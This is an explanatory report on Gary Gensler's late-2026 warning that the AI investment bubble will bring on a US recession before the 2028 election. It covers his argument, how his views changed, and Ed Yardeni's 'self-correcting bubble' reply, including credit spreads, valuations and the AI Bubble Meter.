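# Gary Gensler's warning that the AI bubble will cause a US recession before the 2028 election

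## What Gensler said, and when

On 16 November 2026, CNN published an interview with Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock and bond markets, from 2021 to 2025. Gensler called the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) a bubble. He expected investors to lower their valuations of AI companies and the economy to weaken before the presidential election of November 2028, with damage on the scale of the dot-com bust, the collapse of internet shares in the early 2000s. Within days, news outlets in several languages repeated the forecast, mostly as a single line saying that the AI bubble will burst and cause a US recession before the 2028 election.

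A bubble exists when asset prices or investment are so far above what future income can support that they must fall. In AI, the assets are mostly technology shares, and the investment is mostly capital expenditure (capex), which is company spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. A recession is a significant fall in activity across the whole economy that lasts more than a few months. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body, decides afterwards when each US recession began and ended. Growth can slow and share prices can fall a long way without a recession.

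### The wording of the forecast

Gensler told CNN, "It's already a bubble," according to Tom's Guide's *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst*. He argued that a new technology attracts heavy investment, and then "you come to a point where it plateaus. It retrenches." His examples were the railways, electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s.

Gensler expected "this repricing and a softening of the economy that happens before November 2028", a milder prediction than most headlines reported. He used the word "recession" in a different sentence, saying that "the only question is if it's a soft recession or something more dramatic". CNN combined the two statements, and most other outlets followed.

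CNN also released a video in which the wording differs a little. *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the line about a soft recession and then this one: "I think that's going to start to happen before the election in 2028." If Gensler spoke the two sentences in that order, he was predicting that a recession would start before the election and doubting only how bad it would be, so CNN's combined version seems a fair reading. But "start to happen" leaves room for most of the damage to come after the vote. Gensler also said that he could not tell "exactly when and how stormy", and in an interview posted four days later (Power and Consequences, 2026, in *Agents of Tech*) he expected "some breakage" within 18 to 30 months, a window that runs into 2029.

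Gensler said the downturn could be "significant", on a par with the dot-com bust. He thought it would be less "harsh" than the financial crisis of 2008, which began with the collapse of risky mortgage lending. The Independent News' *‘Soft recession or something more dramatic’* quotes both adjectives.

Gensler expected the hyperscalers, the handful of very large cloud businesses that build most AI data centres, to survive. Fortune (2026) names Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google) and Amazon among them. He expected trouble at the neoclouds, newer and smaller firms that rent out specialised computing power, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. "It's these neocloud companies where we're going to see some breakage and bankruptcies," he said, as CryptoPotato's *Former SEC Chair Warns When the AI Boom Will Cause a Recession* reports. In the week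 before the interview, CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, told investors to expect an interest bill of $1.1 billion for a single quarter, on debt of $47 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Gensler Warns AI Bubble Will Burst Before 2028* (2026).

### "Too much money, too fast"

Gensler's sharpest criticism was of the industry's lenders. He wondered why they were lending so much, and added, "I think history will show that they loaned too much money, too fast." The English quotation comes from Freedom Bunker, a weak source on its own, but the versions in other languages agree with it. In Antena 3's *Un fost oficial de pe Wall Street anunță*, a long Romanian rendering of CNN's article, "they" refers to creditors, and in Omni's *Finanstopp*, a short Swedish summary, it refers to lenders. Mediafax's *Avertisment de la vârful pieței bursiere din SUA*, which took the remarks from the French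 newspaper Le Figaro, adds "financial markets" in brackets as the subject of "loaned".

Gensler said "too much" about the loans, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *Экс-глава SEC Генслер* applies "too much, too fast" to the spending on AI infrastructure, which it puts at about $800 billion a year. Gensler did remark on the size of the spending, and said that the big technology companies were spending five times as much in 2026 as three years earlier. The difference matters because a hyperscaler that spends too much out of its own profits hurts its shareholders, while a lender that lends too much may pass its losses on to other parts of the financial system.

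The $800 billion is someone else's estimate. The Express Tribune's *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (2026) gives it as the upper end of "some estimates", and *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) links that phrase to a Wall Street Journal article. Asianet Newsable's *Former SEC Chair Gary Gensler Says AI Trade Is ‘Unlikely To Last’* reports a similar forecast from Bank of America's research arm, which expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together to make about $795 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027. In June, Fortune had put the hyperscalers' total for 2026 at more than $700 billion. So $800 billion is a sensible round number for one year of spending by the largest companies, though it leaves out the neoclouds if the Bank of America figure is the right comparison.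 Gensler's "five times" would imply roughly $160 billion in 2023.

Gensler also complained that outsiders cannot see how much risk the lenders carry, and he named circular financing and off-balance-sheet financing. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or lends to it, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Off-balance-sheet financing covers obligations that do not appear as a company's own debt, such as guarantees, future leases or the debts of a separate entity.

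### What CNN added

Several statements that now circulate as Gensler's were CNN's own commentary. The most important is that money is pouring into AI faster than companies can turn it into profit, and that this imbalance cannot last. Antena 3 attributes that claim to CNN, as does *SEC前主席：AI泡沫可能破裂 2028大選前導致經濟衰退*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. World Journal also attributes the worry that firms are investing and borrowing too much to CNN, whereas Kommersant attributes it to Gensler. Similarly, Antena 3 says in its own narration that neoclouds rely on heavy debt, while CryptoPotato attributes that description to Gensler.

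Gensler would not obviously reject any of this. In the video he said that capital markets "fund the infrastructure in anticipation of revenues, but the revenues come later", which is close to CNN's point about profits. His statement is weaker, though, because it allows that late revenue may still come in time for a company with patient shareholders, which CNN's version rules out.

Gensler does not mention forced asset sales in any of these accounts. Such sales happen when a borrower must raise cash or a lender has seized collateral, and they usually fetch low prices. They are a familiar way for bankruptcies to spread, so a reader could easily infer them from his talk of breakage among indebted firms.

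### Who Gensler is

Gensler was a partner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, then served in the Treasury under Bill Clinton and worked as a congressional aide, according to Weinstein's profile from Gensler's time at the SEC, *Ο πρόεδρος της SEC προειδοποιεί για πιθανές 'νάρκες' της ΑΙ στις αγορές*. Under Barack Obama he chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees markets in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. He then taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until Joe Biden's administration brought him to the SEC.

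Gensler was interested in AI before the boom. In 2019, Weinstein writes, he asked the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry how to learn the subject, and Madry handed him an 800-page textbook on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. Gensler took this as a test and stayed away for months while he read the book. In 2020 he and a student published a paper on the dangers of deep learning for the financial system. Days after leaving the SEC he returned to MIT, where he is now a professor of the practice. He still believes in the technology but objects to how investors and lenders are paying for it.

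CNN wrote that Gensler "appears" to be the highest-ranking former federal regulator to warn publicly of a recession that AI might cause. The Chinese version of the article, 金融界's *AI盛宴恐变经济噩梦！华尔街前监管巨头警告：AI泡沫或在2028年大选前破裂* (2026), keeps the qualification, but Antena 3 and World Journal both dropped it. The description is plausible, since few people have run two federal market regulators, but it is narrow. It covers only former regulators who warned of a recession, so it excludes the better-known figures CNN listed beside him: Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff and the investor Mike Novogratz. Rogoff had given a warning about as strong three weeks earlier, when he told the Los Angeles Times, in *As vote nears, Trump’s AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026), that share prices could plausibly fall by 30% or more and that this "could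 easily lead to a recession".

Gensler said in September that the AI trade was "unlikely to last". His later warning added that the bubble would cause a US recession before the 2028 election.

### The autumn of 2026

The interview came after about two months of bad news for AI investors. Technology shares had risen strongly over the summer, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had reached record highs. In September a whistleblower's warning that AI might threaten human existence spread widely. The heads of two leading AI developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for slower development of new models, investors began to doubt future demand for data centres, and an index of chip shares lost more than 5% in five days, according to Asianet Newsable. In October Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day after reporting slower growth in search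 advertising than analysts had predicted. Credit also tightened. Elon Musk wrote on 25 October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk was not a neutral observer, since his company SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs, but by 9 November *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* (Scherer, 2026) was also describing several weeks of heavy losses in AI-linked shares and bonds.

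The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections on 3 November made things worse. Polls had found wide opposition to new data centres among voters of both parties, and investors now feared limits on construction. On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, after reports of his relationship with a businesswoman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. A shock to a few companies can now move the whole market because, by the Los Angeles Times' count, firms that depend on AI make up about 70% of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies.

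Anthropic was due to go public that same week. It planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, raising up to $64.4 billion, and to raise another $26 billion privately from its largest suppliers. Freedom Bunker put the total at $90.4 billion, more than SpaceX had raised in its own offering. The private portion is an example of the arrangement that worries Gensler, in which suppliers invest in a company that buys from them.

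Serving officials were also uneasy about AI. On the Friday before the interview, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published a survey in which 87% of its market contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. On Monday, the day of the interview, its chair, Kevin Warsh, said Fed staff were modelling three AI scenarios. In the worst of them, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* reports that Boris Vujcic, the bank's vice-president, warned the same day of sudden and heavy losses if investors changed their minds about AI. Gensler, who is no longer in office, gave a date, whereas Warsh called his scenarios illustrations rather than forecasts and Vujcic spoke only of what could happen.

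### Yardeni and the points in dispute

CNN also sought an opposing view from Ed Yardeni, president of Yardeni Research, who was chief economist at Deutsche Bank when the dot-com bubble burst. Yardeni called Gensler's warning a "plausible scenario" but thought it more likely that AI shares were already deflating and need not crash. He described this as a "self-correcting bubble", using "bubble" more loosely than Gensler does. Yardeni means a market that occasionally rises too fast but falls back before prices get far out of line with earnings, whereas Gensler means one that has already gone too far.

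The two men also have different things in view. Yardeni's reply was mainly about share prices, and Gensler's harshest words were about loans. Both could turn out partly right, if shares sank gradually while a number of neoclouds went bankrupt. Which of them is nearer the truth about the economy depends on several questions:

- Can revenue from AI grow fast enough to pay for the data centres? If it can, the spending may level off without a slump.

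- How much of the building rests on borrowed money, and who would bear the losses? Gensler says that outsiders cannot tell, which would make his own forecast hard to check as well.

- Would bankruptcies among neoclouds stop there, or would they reach the lenders, the chipmakers and eventually the hyperscalers?

- Are railways, electricity and the internet good guides to AI? Gensler's case leans heavily on them.

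- Would a fall in AI shares and spending be enough to cause a recession? CNN's article noted that not every bubble that bursts has done so.

- Why before November 2028? In the remarks that these outlets reported, Gensler gave no reason for choosing that date.

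## Gensler's argument and how it changed

Gensler has made his case in parts, in talks and interviews over more than a year. The strongest version of it, with the parts in order, is as follows.

1. Investors pay for the infrastructure of a new technology before it earns much, because they expect the revenue to come later.

2. In AI, the spending has run far ahead of the revenue.

3. Lenders have supplied part of the money, and they have supplied too much of it too quickly. Circular and off-balance-sheet deals hide how much.

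4. At some point growth levels off. AI need not fail for this to happen. Demand only has to grow more slowly than the builders and their lenders assumed.

5. The weakest borrowers, mostly neoclouds, cannot repay their debts or replace them with new loans, and some go bankrupt.

6. Investors mark down AI shares, lenders grow cautious and companies cut their building plans.

7. AI construction has become so large a part of the economy that these cuts, together with the fall in share prices, bring on a recession.

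The link between the fifth and sixth steps is a guess at what Gensler means. He told CNN that some neoclouds would go bankrupt and that a repricing was coming, but he didn't say that the bankruptcies would cause the repricing. World Journal calls the neoclouds the first domino to fall, which suggests a chain, but the metaphor seems to be the newspaper's own. The argument works in either order, and Gensler may expect the repricing to come first, since a neocloud whose shares and bonds have slumped will struggle to raise the money to pay its debts.

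### Which steps he supports

Gensler's evidence for the first step is historical. He set it out most fully in EconoFact's podcast interview *On AI in Finance*, published on 3 May 2026. He said economists study eight or twelve general-purpose technologies from the past 200 years, meaning inventions that change most of the economy, from canals and railways to electricity and the internet. He said booms in them "generally lead to some recessions or softening afterwards", which is a cautious claim and has exceptions.

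Gensler supports the second step with figures that he has repeated, with small changes, all year. They show a large gap between one year's investment and one year's revenue, but a data centre built in 2026 should earn money for several years. A ratio of eight to one is therefore less alarming if revenue is growing fast. It becomes a serious problem if revenue stalls, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth step.

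Gensler supports the fourth step only by analogy. In May he compared AI data centres to the half-empty laboratory buildings left over from a biotech boom around Boston, and said the AI buildings "aren't filled up yet". His evidence for this was the low revenue. But a data centre can run at full capacity and still earn little if its owner sells computing power cheaply or its customers give their own products away. He did not mention idle chips, cancelled orders or falling GPU rental prices, which would be signs of a real plateau.

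Gensler's argument in the November interview depends most on the third step, which he supports least. He names the kinds of deal that worry him but doesn't say how much has been borrowed, and when he says "history will show", he is predicting how people will later judge the lenders. The fifth step follows easily if the third is right. According to Omni's summary of the CNN article, indebted companies may struggle to repay their loans if the boom slows.

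The last step of Gensler's argument is better founded than he makes it sound. He told EconoFact that AI investment had tripled in two years to 2.5 to 2.75% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the US produces in a year. If so, it rose by about 1.7 percentage points of GDP, or more than 0.8 points a year. The boost to American output was smaller, because part of that money paid for imported equipment. If companies kept spending the same amount each year, that boost would disappear. Gensler does not make this calculation, but it explains why a plateau alone could hurt the economy, though losing a source of growth falls far short of a recession.

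In his May interview, Gensler also made a second argument, which most reports of the November warning leave out. If the bets on AI pay off, he said, AI will disrupt many other businesses, and investors may be overvaluing those instead. He pointed to private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks, where lenders to software companies already faced questions about this. If AI grows more slowly than investors hope, the overvalued companies are OpenAI and its rivals. On this view, some shares or loans are overvalued whichever way the technology goes, which makes the warning harder to refute. However, a slump in software loans caused by AI's success would be a different event from the one he described to CNN.

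### An earlier and different fear

Gensler has warned publicly about AI since 2020, but for years his warnings were about the financial industry's use of it. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gensler and Lily Bailey, then an MIT undergraduate and his research assistant, considered what would happen once most of the industry made its decisions with deep learning. They thought financial firms would become more alike and more closely connected, and that rules written for older methods would leave gaps.

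Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* summarises the five routes to a crisis that the paper describes. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same predictions, so firms crowd into and out of the same investments. Firms could also share a weakness in the design of their models, much as the whole industry relied on three credit-rating agencies before 2008. Lightly regulated start-ups would probably adopt the technology sooner than big banks, and risky business would move to them. Models at different firms might begin to act together, and regulators might notice only afterwards. Standardised chatbots could steer large numbers of customers the same way at once. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes the paper's conclusion that deep learning "is likely to increase systemic risks", meaning risks to the whole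 financial system.

As chair of the SEC, Gensler took this worry to a wider public. In *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club*, Gensler (2023) explained why he expected only a few AI companies to dominate. Training a large model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, which favours large companies. Other companies then build their products on a few "base models", and data from those products help to improve the base models. If most of Wall Street ends up relying on the same one or two base models, many firms will buy and sell at the same time. Economists call this herding, and it can turn an ordinary fall in prices into a crash.

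Gensler's language grew stronger over the following months. That summer he told the New York Times that AI would be at the heart of future financial crises, according to *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. ‘will be the center of future crises’* (Morris and Daniel, 2023). In October he told the Financial Times that such a crisis was "nearly unavoidable" within a decade without new regulation. The Washington Times (2023) noted that he was trying to build support for the SEC's proposed AI rules at the time. ABI's *AI-Caused Financial Crisis ‘Nearly Unavoidable’ Without Regulation* explains that he thought the problem was hard because regulators mostly supervise one institution at a time, while this risk runs across all of them. He made the same point that December to a committee of the main US financial regulators, in *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Gensler, 2023).

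In 2023, Gensler told the Financial Times to expect the crisis in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and in an interview with Bloomberg, which Vereckey quotes, he spoke of "the crisis of 2032 or 2028". He was therefore naming 2028 at least three years before the CNN interview, but for a crisis with a different cause. The repeated year may be a coincidence, but anyone who cites his 2023 warnings as early versions of the present one is confusing two predictions.

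The herding theory also has doubters. Morris and Daniel report that Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of Bridgewater, who is enthusiastic about AI, said in 2023 that using large language models (the kind behind chatbots) to pick shares was "a hopeless path". If most fund managers agree with him, few will make the same trade on one chatbot's advice. Gensler told EconoFact that 80 or 90% of the AI in finance was still the older kind that looks for patterns in data. The shared base model he fears is therefore not yet dominant, although firms that use older methods can still herd if they buy the same data.

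Gensler still holds the theory. He told EconoFact that a crisis centred on a shared AI model might come in the 2030s, and he described a simpler way for it to start. In the film *Her*, a virtual assistant goes offline, and her user learns that she has been talking to 8,316 other people. Gensler imagined 8,316 banks and insurers losing the same model at the same moment. He predicted such an event again in a June interview with Bloomberg, which CEOInterviews' *Former SEC Chair Gary Gensler Talks SpaceX & Mega IPO Risks* (2026) summarises.

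Gensler's two warnings depend on almost opposite conditions. Herding becomes dangerous once finance relies heavily on AI, so the technology must first succeed. The crash he described to CNN would happen because that success came too late or fell short of what investors paid for. Both could still happen, one after the other. A crash that put weaker AI developers out of business would leave banks with fewer models to choose from, the concentration he warned about in 2023.

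### A boom, or perhaps a bubble

Gensler turned to the cost of AI later. He was already uneasy about share prices when he spoke at a Silicon Valley conference on 27 September 2025. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPOST reported his remarks in *A Company Not Using AI is the Slow Deer in Finance* (2025). US shares were worth about $67 trillion, against annual output of $30 trillion, and cost about 31 times the past year's earnings. He said the companies were great but wondered whether they were "priced for perfection", so that any disappointment would hurt their share prices.

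However, he was reassuring about debt. He said Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could afford to spend $300 billion on AI infrastructure because they had the cash. Unlike the railway boom and the housing bubble that ended in 2008, he said, "this one isn't fueled by debt. That's an important distinction." But he added that debt "can still creep in through smaller infrastructure players". That description fits the neoclouds, which he told CNN 14 months later he expected to go bankrupt.

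Gensler was more worried a few months later, at the MIT Sloan Investment Conference. *The Fed, AI, and economic uncertainty* (Mayor, 2026) does not give the exact date, but the conference took place early in 2026, before war in the Middle East upset the markets and before Kevin Warsh took over at the Federal Reserve. Gensler left open whether AI was a boom or a bubble. Companies had invested $400 billion in data centres and other AI infrastructure in 2025, and he estimated that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had brought in about $50 billion. "There's a disequilibrium. It's got to sort itself out somewhere," he said, and he saw more risk of loss than chance of gain. Peter Fisher, a former Treasury official and BlackRock executive who also spoke, was more concerned about repayment. He said that nearly all of the cost is fixed, so investors "have got to worry about whether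 they're going to get paid back".

Gensler also said at the conference that American growth could slow over five to ten years for reasons that had little to do with AI. These included the US retreat from the international trade and security order, cuts in federal research spending and lower immigration. He thought share prices might not yet reflect them. A weak economy in 2028 could therefore be partly the result of these other causes.

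By May Gensler was citing larger sums. He told EconoFact that Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan expected between $700 billion and $800 billion of spending on data centres and related building in 2026. He put this at 2.5 to 2.75% of GDP, slightly above the 2.3 to 2.7% implied by output of $30 trillion. Revenue was perhaps an eighth or a tenth of the spending. He said railway building, the boom he most often compares with AI, had peaked at 6 or 7% of GDP in the 1870s, so AI spending was well under half as large relative to the economy.

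Gensler then said an optimist would reply that the data centres will fill up, and that this boom differs from the railways because investors are paying for it largely through the stock market rather than with debt. Shares might be too expensive, but the recession that followed when the internet bubble burst was not deep, whereas the collapse of the railways led to what he called a great depression. He neither accepted nor rejected this reply, which was close to what he had said himself in Silicon Valley seven months earlier.

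In a remark included in the profile accompanying CEOInterviews' *Gary Gensler on AI systemic risk*, Gensler put spending at about $750 billion and "native" AI revenue at $100 billion to $150 billion. He said it was "plausible we'll have that reckoning at some point in time".

| Where he gave the figures | AI investment in a year | AI revenue in a year | Investment per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
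| MIT conference, early 2026 (figures for 2025) | $400 billion | about $50 billion | $8 |
| EconoFact, May 2026 | $700–800 billion | an eighth to a tenth of investment, or about $70–100 billion | $8–10 |
| CEOInterviews profile, 2026 | about $750 billion | $100–150 billion | $5–7.50 |

The revenue figures may not all count the same things, so the last column is only a rough guide. It shows little sign that revenue was falling further behind proportionally, though the gap in dollars widened from $350 billion to at least $600 billion.

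Gensler was wary in these months, and he kept returning to shares. Power and Consequences, the podcast he presents with the MIT economist Simon Johnson, had an episode on AI. The published description lists jobs, productivity and policy as the topics and does not mention debt. In the June interview with Bloomberg, he was struck that SpaceX, on its first day of trading, was worth about 120 times its annual revenue while making no profit, and he asked how that would play out over the next two to five years. He also took an $85 billion offering by Google as a sign of the "enormous interest" in AI. He told Freakonomics Radio, when discussing America's bet on AI, that "something has to give", but the programme's summary does not include a date.

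### What changed by November

In the spring, Gensler would not say whether AI was a bubble. In November he said it already was one and told CNN's audience that he "would be battening down some hatches", as Tom's Guide reports. The gap between spending and revenue does not obviously explain the change, because on his own figures it was proportionally as wide at the start of the year, when he left the question open.

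Borrowing is the likelier explanation. In September 2025 Gensler said that debt was not driving the boom. In May he attributed that argument to a hypothetical optimist and did not endorse it. By November he was blaming the lenders. World Journal's Chinese translation of his best-known line also includes a little more than most English reports do. After saying that lenders had lent too much, too fast, he adds that this is essentially how a boom turns into a bubble. If the translation is faithful, excessive lending is part of what he means by "bubble", and "It's already a bubble" was as much about loans as about share prices.

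That is still an inference, because Gensler has not said in any of the remarks news outlets quoted that borrowing changed his mind, and he gave no debt figures that would show when it might have done so. The autumn's falls in AI shares and the sudden difficulty AI companies had in raising loans in October may also have influenced him. Or his view may have changed less than it appears, since a long podcast leaves more room for the other side's case than a few quotations in a news story.

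His opinion of AI hardly changed during this period. In 2023 he ranked it with the internet and the mass production of cars. In 2025 he said that a financial firm that did not use AI would be "the slow deer" that gets left behind, and early in 2026 he told investors that they would probably miss out if they had no view of how AI would affect the economy. These views are consistent with his warning, because investors can lose money on an important technology. The internet became as important as its promoters said it would, but many people who bought internet shares in 1999 still lost most of their money.

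The change in his view of debt fits poorly with the size of the slump he now expects. In May he compared past crashes by how investors had paid for the boom: borrowed money led to a depression in the 1870s, and money from the stock market led to a mild recession in 2001. If lenders have now put too much into AI, the same reasoning suggests a slump worse than 2001. Yet in November he still used the dot-com crash as his measure. He may think that the dangerous loans are mostly in the neoclouds, and that the giants, which he expects to survive, can absorb their own losses. The damage would then fall between a stock-market crash and a banking crisis, which is roughly what he forecasts.

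## Yardeni's reply: a bubble that corrects itself

Ed Yardeni accepts that AI is in a bubble of some kind, that some companies got credit too cheaply and that a few neoclouds will go bankrupt, but he disagrees with Gensler about what happens next. He thinks bond investors have already spotted the bad risks and will charge those borrowers more, which will slow the building of data centres before the country has far too many. Omni reports that he told CNN the autumn's fall in share prices had already cooled the market and made a larger crash less likely.

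Yardeni had made most of this case in notes to investors and television interviews in October and early November 2026, before CNN asked him about Gensler.

### How the air gets out

His argument runs roughly in this order:

1. Investors worry that AI companies are spending too much, and AI shares fall.

2. Bond investors charge the riskier AI companies more for credit, or stop lending to them.

3. Those companies build less. Shortages and local opposition slow down the stronger ones too.

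4. The industry therefore puts up fewer data centres that it cannot fill.

5. With less excess capacity, the boom lasts longer and no slump follows.

On 17 October Yardeni (2026) wrote in *US MARKET CALL* that bond investors were demanding wider credit spreads (the extra interest that companies pay compared with the US government) on the debt of "dodgier" borrowers such as CoreWeave and Oracle. These companies' rising cost of credit, he wrote, "should deflate the AI bubble without bursting it". Later that month he told CNBC that bond investors were judging AI companies more strictly and more quickly than the rating agencies were. He considered this the healthiest outcome, according to finanzen.ch's *Entwarnung für KI-Anleger?* (2026).

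The bubble can deflate gently only if everyone else can still get credit, and in October they mostly could. Yardeni (2026), in *Is AI Useless?*, reported that lenders were wary of companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres, but that the biggest technology companies' borrowing costs had not surged relative to those on Treasuries (US government bonds). Investors who fled AI debt bought Treasuries, which halted a slump in the Treasury market. He therefore doubted that trouble in AI bonds would cause an economy-wide credit crunch or a recession.

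BCA Research's *A Framework For Understanding Equity Market Bubbles* (2025), however, concludes that a meaningful tightening of financial conditions "very often pops bubbles". Yardeni could still be right if only weak borrowers have to pay more. But Oracle, his example, already has to pay more, and it is one of the five companies that together account for roughly $800 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Wider spreads also don't fix the loans that lenders have already made, which are what Gensler complains of. They make it harder for neoclouds to refinance old debt, so the same pressure that prevents new bad loans may bring forward defaults on the old ones.

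Yardeni also expects physical and political obstacles, which he calls "speed bumps", to slow construction. Builders are short of electricity, grid connections, chips and workers, and many voters don't want data centres nearby. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship on 3 November after promising to halt new permits until legislators pass regulations. Thomas's *Ed Yardeni Says Slowing AI Boom Is Actually Bullish for Big Tech* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the data-centre additions planned in the US for 2028. Yardeni thinks such limits will make the boom last longer. He told CNBC on 6 November that some states will keep welcoming data centres and that developers elsewhere will have to show they can supply their own power and use water carefully, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Selloff Has Investors Panicking*.

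Yardeni told Bloomberg on 18 November that "speed bumps avoid accidents". According to Asianet Newsable's account of the interview, he also hopes Nvidia will become choosier about financing AI companies, since "then the bond market gets to regulate the AI trade". He evidently shares some of Gensler's dislike of circular financing.

In his note of 17 October, Yardeni doubted that tougher credit would slow capital spending much, because shortages and local opposition had already slowed it. If so, this argument is weaker, because most of the correction comes from shortages, which are a poor way to correct a bubble. A shortage of electricians delays good and bad projects alike, whereas a lender can turn down a data centre that has no customers.

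Yardeni's forecast also depends on growing demand for computing power. As long as that growth continues, his firm expects the obstacles to "slow rather than derail the investment boom", Asianet Newsable reports. Gensler's plateau is the case in which demand falls short of expectations. Slower building would then leave fewer empty data centres, but it could not prevent the shortfall in demand.

As for the companies that fail, Yardeni expects stronger ones to buy them or prop them up. He suggested that Anthropic might use money from its share offering to support struggling neoclouds. Anthropic has made no such promise, and its registration document mentions only general corporate purposes. In the October note he wrote that if some AI debts blew up, "the Godfathers of the AI mafia (along with their protectors in the government)" would clean up the mess, as Michael Corleone does for his brother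 Fredo. (In the film Michael eventually has Fredo killed, which may be closer to what a weak neocloud's shareholders should expect.)

If the government has to absorb the losses, the bubble has not really corrected itself. A rescue also seemed less likely after the midterm elections, where Yardeni (2026) saw "a huge wave of voter hostility toward new data centers" in *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*. He and Gensler both expect neoclouds to fail, and they disagree mainly about how much damage the failures will do to everyone else.

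### Cheap shares and hopeful forecasts

Yardeni's main evidence that the bubble is already deflating is the forward price-to-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by the earnings analysts expect over the next year. According to Asianet Newsable, chip shares traded at about 13.5 times forward earnings on 2 November, compared with 18.5 for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. By 20 November the S&P 500's ratio had fallen to 16.4, its lowest since 2022. In a bubble, one would expect the most fashionable shares to be the most expensive relative to earnings, but chip shares were cheaper than the index.

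An earlier note, Yardeni QuickTakes' *a bubble in bubble fears*, makes a similar comparison with the dot-com years. At the time of the note, technology and communications companies made up 44.9% of the S&P 500's value and 37.4% of its expected earnings. In the dot-com bubble, those proportions peaked at 40.7% and 23.8% in 1999 and 2000. Investors were therefore paying about 70% more per dollar of expected profit for these companies than for the index as a whole during the dot-com bubble, compared with 20% more at the time of the note.

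Low ratios are reassuring only if chip companies earn what analysts expect. Analysts expected the industry's earnings to grow by 114.3% in 2026 and by another 77.9% in 2027, to nearly four times their 2025 level. If earnings instead stayed at their 2026 level, the same share prices would be roughly 22 times forward earnings, and chip shares would be more expensive than the market. Much of that profit comes from companies that Yardeni hopes will slow their building.

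In *If this really is an AI bubble, let's see some more inflation*, Kawa calls a period of unsustainable profits, such as the one before the 2008 crisis, an "earnings bubble". Kawa thinks that if AI shares have already peaked, people will look back on the boom as partly an earnings bubble and partly a valuation bubble. The investment firm GMO (2026) also distrusts record profits. It notes that investors paid record multiples of record earnings in 1929 (21 times) and 2000 (35 times), and it expects the deflating AI bubble to cause "a major stumble for the economy". According to *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026), the S&P 500 stood at 19.5 times the past year's earnings on 1 December, close to GMO's figure for 1929 but far below its figure for 2000.

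Yardeni also doubts the forecasts. Asianet Newsable's *Ed Yardeni Says Anthropic Earnings Will Offer Clearer Picture Of AI Adoption* reports that around 20 November he suspected "some irrational exuberance" among analysts, who had not allowed for the speed bumps. They expected the S&P 500 companies to earn $496 a share in 2028, while he expected $450. On 5 December, Yardeni (2026) gave an estimate of $475 in *US MARKET CALL*.

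### The AI Bubble Meter

On 21 October Yardeni's firm published the AI Bubble Meter, an experimental tool it had built with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The meter has two dials, each running to 100. One combines four signs of a bubble: valuations, households' exposure to shares, recent market returns and private investment. The other combines credit growth and Treasury yields, two possible triggers of a bear market (a fall of at least 20% from the peak). The bubble dial read 83, which the firm classes as high, and the trigger dial read 34, which it classes as low.

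According to Asianet Newsable, 54 quarters since 1965 had a high bubble reading and a low trigger reading, and a bear market began within two years in 9% of them. The median two-year return on the S&P 500 was a gain of 18.3% after inflation. When both readings were high, the share followed by a bear market rose to 42%, and the median return was a loss of 12.5%.

The meter supports Gensler's claim that there is a bubble. It bears almost directly on his timing, because a two-year period starting in October 2026 ends just before the 2028 election. But the 9% is weaker evidence than it looks.

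The 9% is five of the 54 quarters. A bear market counts against every quarter in the two years before it begins, so one bear market could account for all five. Neighbouring quarters are also almost the same observation, since their two-year windows overlap by 21 months. If the 54 quarters came mostly in long runs, as one would expect in booms, they amount to perhaps seven separate periods. One more bear market could have raised the 9% to as much as 24%.

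The firm may also have fitted the meter to the past. When it tested the meter on old data, it found that credit and interest rates, the two triggers, marked the timing of downturns better than valuations did. If it chose the triggers for that reason, the gap between 9% and 42% partly reflects how well they fit history the firm already knew. The next downturn will be a fairer test. Yardeni's firm describes the meter as a work in progress.

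Gensler predicted a recession, so even a perfect forecast of bear markets would not settle the argument with him. No recession followed the 2022 bear market, for example. The firm also noted that credit was not very stretched outside AI, but Gensler is worried about AI loans, which may barely affect the credit indicator because it covers the whole economy.

The interest-rate dial could soon move. By October the yield on two-year Treasuries had risen 1.15 percentage points from its low of the previous December, and rises of 2 to 3.5 points came before the market peaks of 2000 and the mid-2000s. In early December investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate within days and about three times over the following year, according to Yardeni (2026), in *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD*. The two-year yield already reflects these expected increases, so they may not push it much higher. But Yardeni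 wanted increases of half a percentage point, because he thought the economy was strong, and this is a milder form of what his own tool uses as a trigger.

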